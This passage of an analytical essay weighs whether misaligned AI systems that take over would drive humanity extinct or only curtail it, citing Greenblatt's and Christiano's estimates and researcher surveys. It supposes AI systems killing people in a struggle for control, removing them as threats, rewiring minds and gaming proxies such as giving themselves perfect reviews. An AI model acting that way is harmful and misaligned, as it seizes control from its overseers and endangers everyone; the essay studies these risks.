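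$$\ln Y-\ln(Y-10)$$

Suppose an AI system controls the whole economy and must give up 10 units of resources to keep humans alive. If the value it places on resources is logarithmic, it loses 0.105 when the economy has 100 units and 0.0001 when it has 100,000. If value is linear, the loss is 10 in both cases, even though 10 units are a tenth of the smaller economy and a ten-thousandth of the larger one.

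If human survival has no weight in the score, both the linear and the logarithmic system take the 10 units however rich they become. If survival adds 0.001 to the score each year, the linear system still takes the units, but the logarithmic one spares people once the economy exceeds about 10,000 units. Everyone may already be dead by then, because the same system would have let people die when the economy had only 100 units, unless it planned far enough ahead to accept the early loss in its score. If the economy jumped from 100 units to 100,000 after one year, the system would have to add up its scores over about 117 years for sparing people to give a higher total.

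A linear system can also spare people if it gives enough weight to their lives. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would never give humans a star to use as they liked, since it could get a hundred times as many points by using the star itself. This would be a very pure form of curtailment. The reader thinks an AI is only about 1% likely to get preferences like these from its training.

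A system that values resources logarithmically loses little by sparing people, but it also gives more weight to any threat from them. Suppose humans might reduce the systems' 100,000 units to a single unit. For a linear system, a 1 in 10,000 chance of this would be as bad as giving up the 10 units people need. For a logarithmic system, a chance of about 1 in 115,000 would be as bad. A logarithmic system would therefore readily spare people if it had made them harmless, but might be quicker than a linear one to remove them if it hadn't.

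Logarithmic value is a form of risk aversion. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very risk averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. A risk-averse system might prefer a modest, safe payment to a gamble on taking over the world. However, people would have to put these measures in place before they lost control, since nobody could enforce the contracts afterwards.

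### What the systems could gain by trade

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it gained from trading with them. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country spends 26 hours making them and the other spends 50. Trade reduces this to 25 and 45 hours.

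But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that the weaker country's work is worth more to the stronger one than its land would be. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay. Soares says the remaining horses are there because some people like having them. He also expects that a capable enough AI would take people apart and use their atoms to make a better trading partner.

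The systems might also spare people because of what others might do in return. An AI might meet aliens who would give it something for having kept humans alive, or who would treat it better for having shown restraint. It might suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for treating a defeated civilisation kindly. Some philosophers also argue for cooperation between parties that can never communicate, where each does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason the same way. Christiano and Greenblatt take these possibilities seriously because sparing people would take so little that a small chance of reward could be enough to justify it.

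Soares says that one prominent version of the argument about distant cooperation has seemed like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has looked at it closely, but he finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt's reader gives the possibilities involving aliens a total of 5% to 10%. The aliens would need to care about humans in particular, rather than being just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other kind. Buyers might also accept stored scans, which would leave humans extinct at least until someone revived them. A system that optimises only for this month's complaints would have no reason to preserve humans for a payment that might arrive in a million years.

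### When slight concern would not save people

In Christiano's account of proxy failure, millions of AI systems pursue different goals, and competition between them could mean that each loses much more by sparing people. If they all slowed down for a month to spare people, they would lose perhaps a billionth of what they could ever have, but a system that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. If its industry doubled every six months, pausing for a month would leave it about 11% smaller than a rival that had been the same size. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The systems could agree to slow down together, but a commenter on Soares's post pointed out that they could also divide everything among themselves and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

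Greenblatt adds that some systems might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose them far more than a billionth of what they value. He notes that impatient systems are also less likely to take over, since they would gain less from it and would be readier to accept a deal. Other systems might have a slight wish to keep people alive but never act on it. People and organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work, though AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

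Even if an AI cared strongly about humans, people could die during its struggle for control. A weak AI might kill a large part of the population because it has no safer way to win, or because it has made threats and decides to carry them out. After winning, it might kill more people to protect its position if that were still insecure. If it later became secure and generous, it could help the survivors, but it couldn't help the dead unless it had scanned their brains before they died.

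Greenblatt thinks the struggle, including failed attempts at takeover, could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most people. He notes that a larger number of rogue AI systems makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from starting a pandemic. But an AI might spare people because it needed human allies for a while.

Christiano suggested in a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP that much depends on how hard people resist. He thought that trying to turn everything off could lead to violent conflict, but he expected people to make little effort to do so. He compared humanity to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible. If he is right, a gradual loss of control through bad proxies might involve fewer deaths at the time than a sudden coup.

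### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's 2025 notes give the most detailed estimate of how many people would die, though he calls them low-effort and the topic very speculative. He assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized practically all power, and guesses that, on average, about half of the people then alive would die. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, which is roughly an estimate of $P(E \mid L)$.

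The largest part of this risk comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from concern or from trade. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because of problems such as competition and impatience. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then raises this figure a little, partly because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive and partly because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

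| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die (including extinction) |
| AI systems that want to kill people or remake them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for control, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average (including extinction) |

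These are personal guesses, and they have varied. In comments on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave one set of figures that implied a one-in-three chance of extinction and another that implied at most 20%.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader with the example about stars shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions, but gives only a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. Suppose we use 12.5% and keep a 15% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, which is Greenblatt's figure after allowing for stronger motives. Then the motive exists and is enough only about 11% of the time, so industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people in nearly 90% of cases, compared with Greenblatt's 25%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the estimated chance that AI systems would care about people at all, which nobody has a good way to measure.

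Greenblatt's definitions also affect the total. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes her against her will into an extremely different person, for example by rewiring her brain so that she adores it, though she would still be alive in the ordinary sense. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, so his 25% leaves out a future in which people survive for a thousand years and then die out.

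### Which proxies would give weight to people

Systems trained on proxies differ from AI with arbitrary goals because most proxies involve people. A system that maximises approval ratings, sales or reports of welfare has a reason to keep people alive only while they are the best source of these, and how long that lasts depends on exactly what the system counts as approval, a sale or a report.

A system that maximises the *number* of good ratings benefits from having more people to give them. If it maximises the *average* rating instead, it benefits from getting rid of dissatisfied people, and it could score as well with ten delighted users as with eight billion. Neither system would need people if it controlled the records. In his AXRP interview, Christiano says that AI systems that want good performance reviews might give themselves perfect ones forever. Humans could survive this, even though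 the systems would no longer need them.

A system that optimises sales needs buyers with money, but those buyers could be other machines, as in the Production Web. Optimising reported welfare seems more likely to keep people alive, because the reports are supposed to measure how people's lives are going, but a system may not need living people to optimise the reports. Greenblatt's reader expects that an AI that took over and still had any goals about humans would nearly always create crude simulations of people who praise its work around the clock.

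Some proxies would even score better if people died. An automated police service that minimises complaints would get its best possible score if nobody were left to complain. Its designers could count complaints per resident instead, so that a smaller population no longer helped, but the system would still score better if residents were unable to complain.

AI systems might also learn a concern for people that no proxy measures. One commenter on Soares's post suggests that systems trained on human culture may learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such systems would leave existing people alone without wanting to create more of them, and would treat octopus people the same way. Another commenter doubts that this concern would last. A motive that leads a fairly weak AI to keep people alive and well might lead it to do something else once it was intelligent enough to satisfy that motive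 in other ways.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that most ways an AI's preferences could be slightly human-like would not lead to a slightly nice future for humanity. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce that behaviour. This is a good argument against expecting humans to receive a fair share of the future. It is a weaker argument against expecting them to survive, because the AI's reluctance to kill people would only have to outweigh the very small sacrifice of keeping them alive.

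Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. In that case, he expects it to build an optimised imitation of them, just as people preserving nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes. He counts this outcome as the AI killing us. Whether humans would literally be extinct depends on how the AI makes the imitation. If it alters living people, they have survived, however little they resemble their former selves. If it builds new beings from a model of humans and lets the originals die, humans are extinct unless the new beings count as their living descendants.

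## The assumptions each outcome needs, compared

Extinction and curtailment begin with the same failures, and which of them follows depends partly on whether the AI systems in control have a reason to keep people alive. Extinction needs some assumptions that curtailment doesn't, and each of them could be false. But curtailment also needs demanding assumptions that extinction doesn't, so extinction isn't necessarily the less likely of the two.

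| Assumption | Curtailment | Extinction as a side effect | Extinction through resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies are imperfect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems run much of the economy and government | Yes | Yes | Usually, though one very capable agent might be enough |
| People fail to correct the proxies in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans stay powerless for ages | Yes, unless the systems do irreversible damage first | No, only until too few people are left to recover | No, only until too few people are left to recover |
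| People survive indefinitely | Yes | No | No |
| The surviving world has little of the value it could have had | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems can manage without human workers | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems plan ahead and expect people to interfere | Not strictly, but it helps to explain permanence | No | Yes |
| Something kills people everywhere | No | Yes, through damage to the environment | Yes, through deliberate killing |
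| Nobody with power protects people | No | Yes | Yes |

Imperfect proxies and failed correction appear in every column. Wide use of AI matters less for extinction through resistance, because the reward-maximising agent in Cohen's argument might defeat humanity without running any of the economy first, though wide use would make its task easier. According to a forum post written with Clarke's help, which compares seven stories of AI takeover, systems already running factories need less skill to seize power than a system that starts with nothing. In Part I of Christiano's account, AI systems need no such skill, because people hand power to them.

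The same post suggests that curtailment also requires quick repairs to AI systems to work moderately well. If they worked very well, people would keep control. If they hardly worked at all, the systems would become so badly misaligned that they would take over violently. The post predicts that everyone would then die, but a violent takeover could leave survivors. Still, the post is probably right that a peaceful decline like the one in Part I needs repairs good enough to prevent open conflict but too weak to keep people in charge.

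### Whether extinction is curtailment with further assumptions

Extinction requires several assumptions that curtailment doesn't. For example, the AI systems would have to keep running without human technicians, whereas under curtailment people could go on working for them indefinitely.

However, extinction doesn't require humans to stay powerless for a very long time. A temporary loss of control can be enough if humans die out before it ends, because nobody would be left to regain control (unless people were revived from stored scans).

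Suppose that after losing control people have a 5% chance each year of regaining it, and a 1% chance each year of dying out. If $q$ is the yearly chance of regaining control and $h$ the yearly chance of dying out, the probability that extinction comes first is

$$\frac{h}{h+q}$$

which is one in six with these numbers. The chance that people are still alive and still powerless after 200 years is $0.94^{200}$, or less than one in 200,000. Permanent curtailment through loss of control practically never happens in this world, yet extinction is a serious risk. If both yearly chances were zero instead, people would certainly survive and would certainly never regain control. So neither outcome's assumptions contain the other's.

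Curtailment is also harder to sustain than it looks, because it lasts only if the chances of recovery and extinction both fall close to zero. Both could fall as the AI systems became more secure and their industry became less dangerous. If each chance were 10% in the first century and halved every century after that, the probability that people would never recover or die out would be about two-thirds.

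Some routes to extinction require a longer loss of control than others. In the earlier illustration, an economy growing by 30% a year took about 33 years to make the Earth's surface unlivable through waste heat, so people who regained control after ten years could still have stopped it. A system that killed people to protect its score could act much sooner.

What extinction by either route does presuppose is some loss of control, so it can't be more likely than loss of control. But it can be more likely than curtailment. In the notation used earlier, $L$ (permanent loss of control) includes every case in which a loss of control leads to extinction, because the dead never regain it. The probability of curtailment through permanent loss of control is therefore at most

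$$P(L)\times\big(1-P(E\mid L)\big)$$

Anyone who puts $P(E\mid L)$ above 50% has to think extinction the likelier of the two, however many assumptions it needs.

### Whether a halfway outcome could last

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued in 2019 that intermediate outcomes are unstable, so he tended to expect one extreme or the other. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expected them to end up with "near-total loss of control over the future".

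Shulman's claim is about control, so it doesn't favour extinction over curtailment. People in a small reserve have lost control of the future almost as completely as if they were dead. If Shulman is right, his claim rules out the milder outcome at the end of Part I, where human values are still one force among many.

Another commenter agreed about the extremes but questioned how people would recover, since somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. This would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions people could check. But if people could check them, supervising AI would have been relatively easy to begin with.

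Whether the middle is unstable depends on how faults accumulate. Suppose AI systems have 100 serious faults between them, and each new generation removes 30% of the existing faults. If each generation also adds new faults equal to 20% of the existing ones, only about 12 remain after 20 generations. If it adds 40%, there are more than 670. In this case the middle is unstable, as Shulman expects. But if each generation adds 30 new faults regardless of how many already exist, the total holds steady at 100. Corruption stays at a fairly steady level in many countries in much the same way. Shulman's argument is most convincing if AI systems do most of the designing and checking of their successors, because faults would then be more likely to cause further faults.

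He also described a possible exception, in which several centres of power are closely balanced and AI systems take over some of them before the others solve alignment. In his example, the United States and China fall to their AI systems, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control. The geopolitical system then preserves both the AI-controlled and the human-controlled states.

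In this patchwork humans aren't extinct, and Japan could shelter people even if nobody survived elsewhere, though it couldn't easily protect them from greenhouse gases released by its neighbours. Whether the patchwork is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future the human-run states keep. If they kept a fifth of the resources, the rest produced nothing of value, and value was proportional to resources, the loss would be 80%. Under Greaves's test, that would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50% but not if it were 90%.

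Richard Ngo argued that peace could last even among AI systems that seek influence, because the most influential systems would have the most to lose in a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. He compared them to world leaders, who could in theory all launch coups at once but show no sign of doing so. Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might become the faster way to gain influence, especially if the systems expected humans to unite and take back what they had lost. He added that military commanders in China had become warlords at around the same time without much coordination.

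If the systems expected to gain most of the universe anyway, Dai said, they might have no reason to take what humans still had. He considered this almost as bad as open catastrophe in terms of the resources humanity would lose. Curtailment could also plausibly last this way, since the systems would gain nothing by attacking people who were no longer a threat.

### Estimates that separate death from loss of control

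In 2023, Christiano published guesses that separate the outcomes unusually well. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, and the chance of an irreversibly damaged future within the same period at 46%.

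| | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Irreversible failure without a takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Failures without a takeover include destructive wars, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments that nobody can undo. On these figures, most people survive in more than half of the futures that humanity has ruined for good, and in about half of takeovers. Extinction must be less likely than the death of most people, because by "most" Christiano meant more than half of humanity. The table ignores deaths that come more than ten years later. He thinks the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures.

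He warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said they change from day to day. In September 2026 he gave a more urgent warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline refers to extinction, but the quoted words are about control and don't imply that his estimate of deaths has changed.

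Two people can disagree much more about the overall risk of doom than about the risk of extinction. One commenter on Christiano's figures gives a 60% chance of doom and a 10% chance of extinction by 2050. The commenter contrasts this with the estimates of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction by 2050 therefore makes up about a sixth of the commenter's probability of doom and at least three-quarters of Buterin's.

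Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about scenarios instead. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied, and they published the results in 2021. The respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each scenario was to have led to it. On average, they gave 18% to Part I of Christiano's account, 16% to Part II, 16% to a single hostile superintelligence, 26% to war and misuse combined, and 25% to other scenarios.

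These percentages don't compare curtailment with extinction. The survey described Part II as ending either in extinction or in the permanent loss of all human influence. It described Part I as the permanent loss of some influence, and excluded cases where Part II or the superintelligence scenario also occurred. A world that began with bad proxies and ended in an open takeover would therefore count under one of those scenarios instead. The researchers also disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. The median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

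### What the larger surveys measure

The survey figure that people quote most often merges the two outcomes. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. It asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk put the question to 241 language models, whose answers probably echo published surveys like this one. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers.

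AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. About 10% of the researchers contacted replied, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

A median of 10% could be consistent with very different beliefs about extinction. If respondents were thinking only of permanent AI takeovers, their probability of extinction would be 2.5% if they agreed with Greenblatt that about a quarter of these end in extinction, and 9% if they thought nine in ten do. Even AI Impacts has blurred the difference, describing earlier results on its wiki as a 5–10% chance of "extinction risk". Attendees at a 2026 summit on existential security answered a similar merged question in February,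 about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%. This higher figure partly reflects selection, since the attendees work on such risks.

Forecasting tournaments usually measure catastrophes by deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if progress is rapid. This definition includes an AI-related pandemic that kills 15% of people before humanity recovers, which is neither extinction nor the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but excludes a permanent takeover that kills no one.

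Some estimates concern extinction alone. An earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Different definitions can't explain this difference, because Hubinger's figure is over twice the 5% that the institute's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gave for a much less deadly catastrophe by 2050.

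The word "catastrophic" can also refer to harm that comes nowhere near extinction or a permanent loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, counts more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. A commenter on another survey, *existential risk from ai survey results*, warns that most estimates "aren't directly comparable" because people define the outcomes differently.

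### When the difference matters morally

A takeover that spares people now alive might leave them comfortable, or at least alive with their families, while extinction within their lifetimes would kill them all. Extinction 300 years from now would kill nobody who is alive today. Someone who cares only about present people should therefore worry mainly about what happens during and soon after a takeover.

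If losing control leads to a curtailed future worth little more than extinction, someone who counts only the total value of the future will care far more about whether humans lose control than about whether they survive the loss. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the curtailed future 1. Losing control reduces the value by 99, and going extinct afterwards reduces it by only 1 more. Christiano takes a similar position in practice. He thinks it matters whether the chance that everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but says the answer makes little difference to his own priorities.

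Greaves notes that extinction looks enormously bad if the value of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear how bad extinction is on a "person-affecting" view, which roughly judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, since those who are never born may have no complaint. Views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and views that emphasise the harm humans do to animals, are also less likely to count extinction as a great loss. People who hold any of these views could still regard a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

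Survival also leaves open the possibility of recovery or lasting misery. In the example above, the curtailed future is worth about 1. A 2% chance that humans later recover a future worth 100 would add 2 to the expected value of survival, while a 1% chance of a miserable future worth −300 would subtract 3. With both chances included, survival would be worth about 0, which is no better than extinction.

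Much therefore depends on what life would be like for the survivors. One commenter asked Christiano how his non-lethal bad futures divide between something like Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and deliberate, efficient torture. His published figures include all of them in the same 26%.
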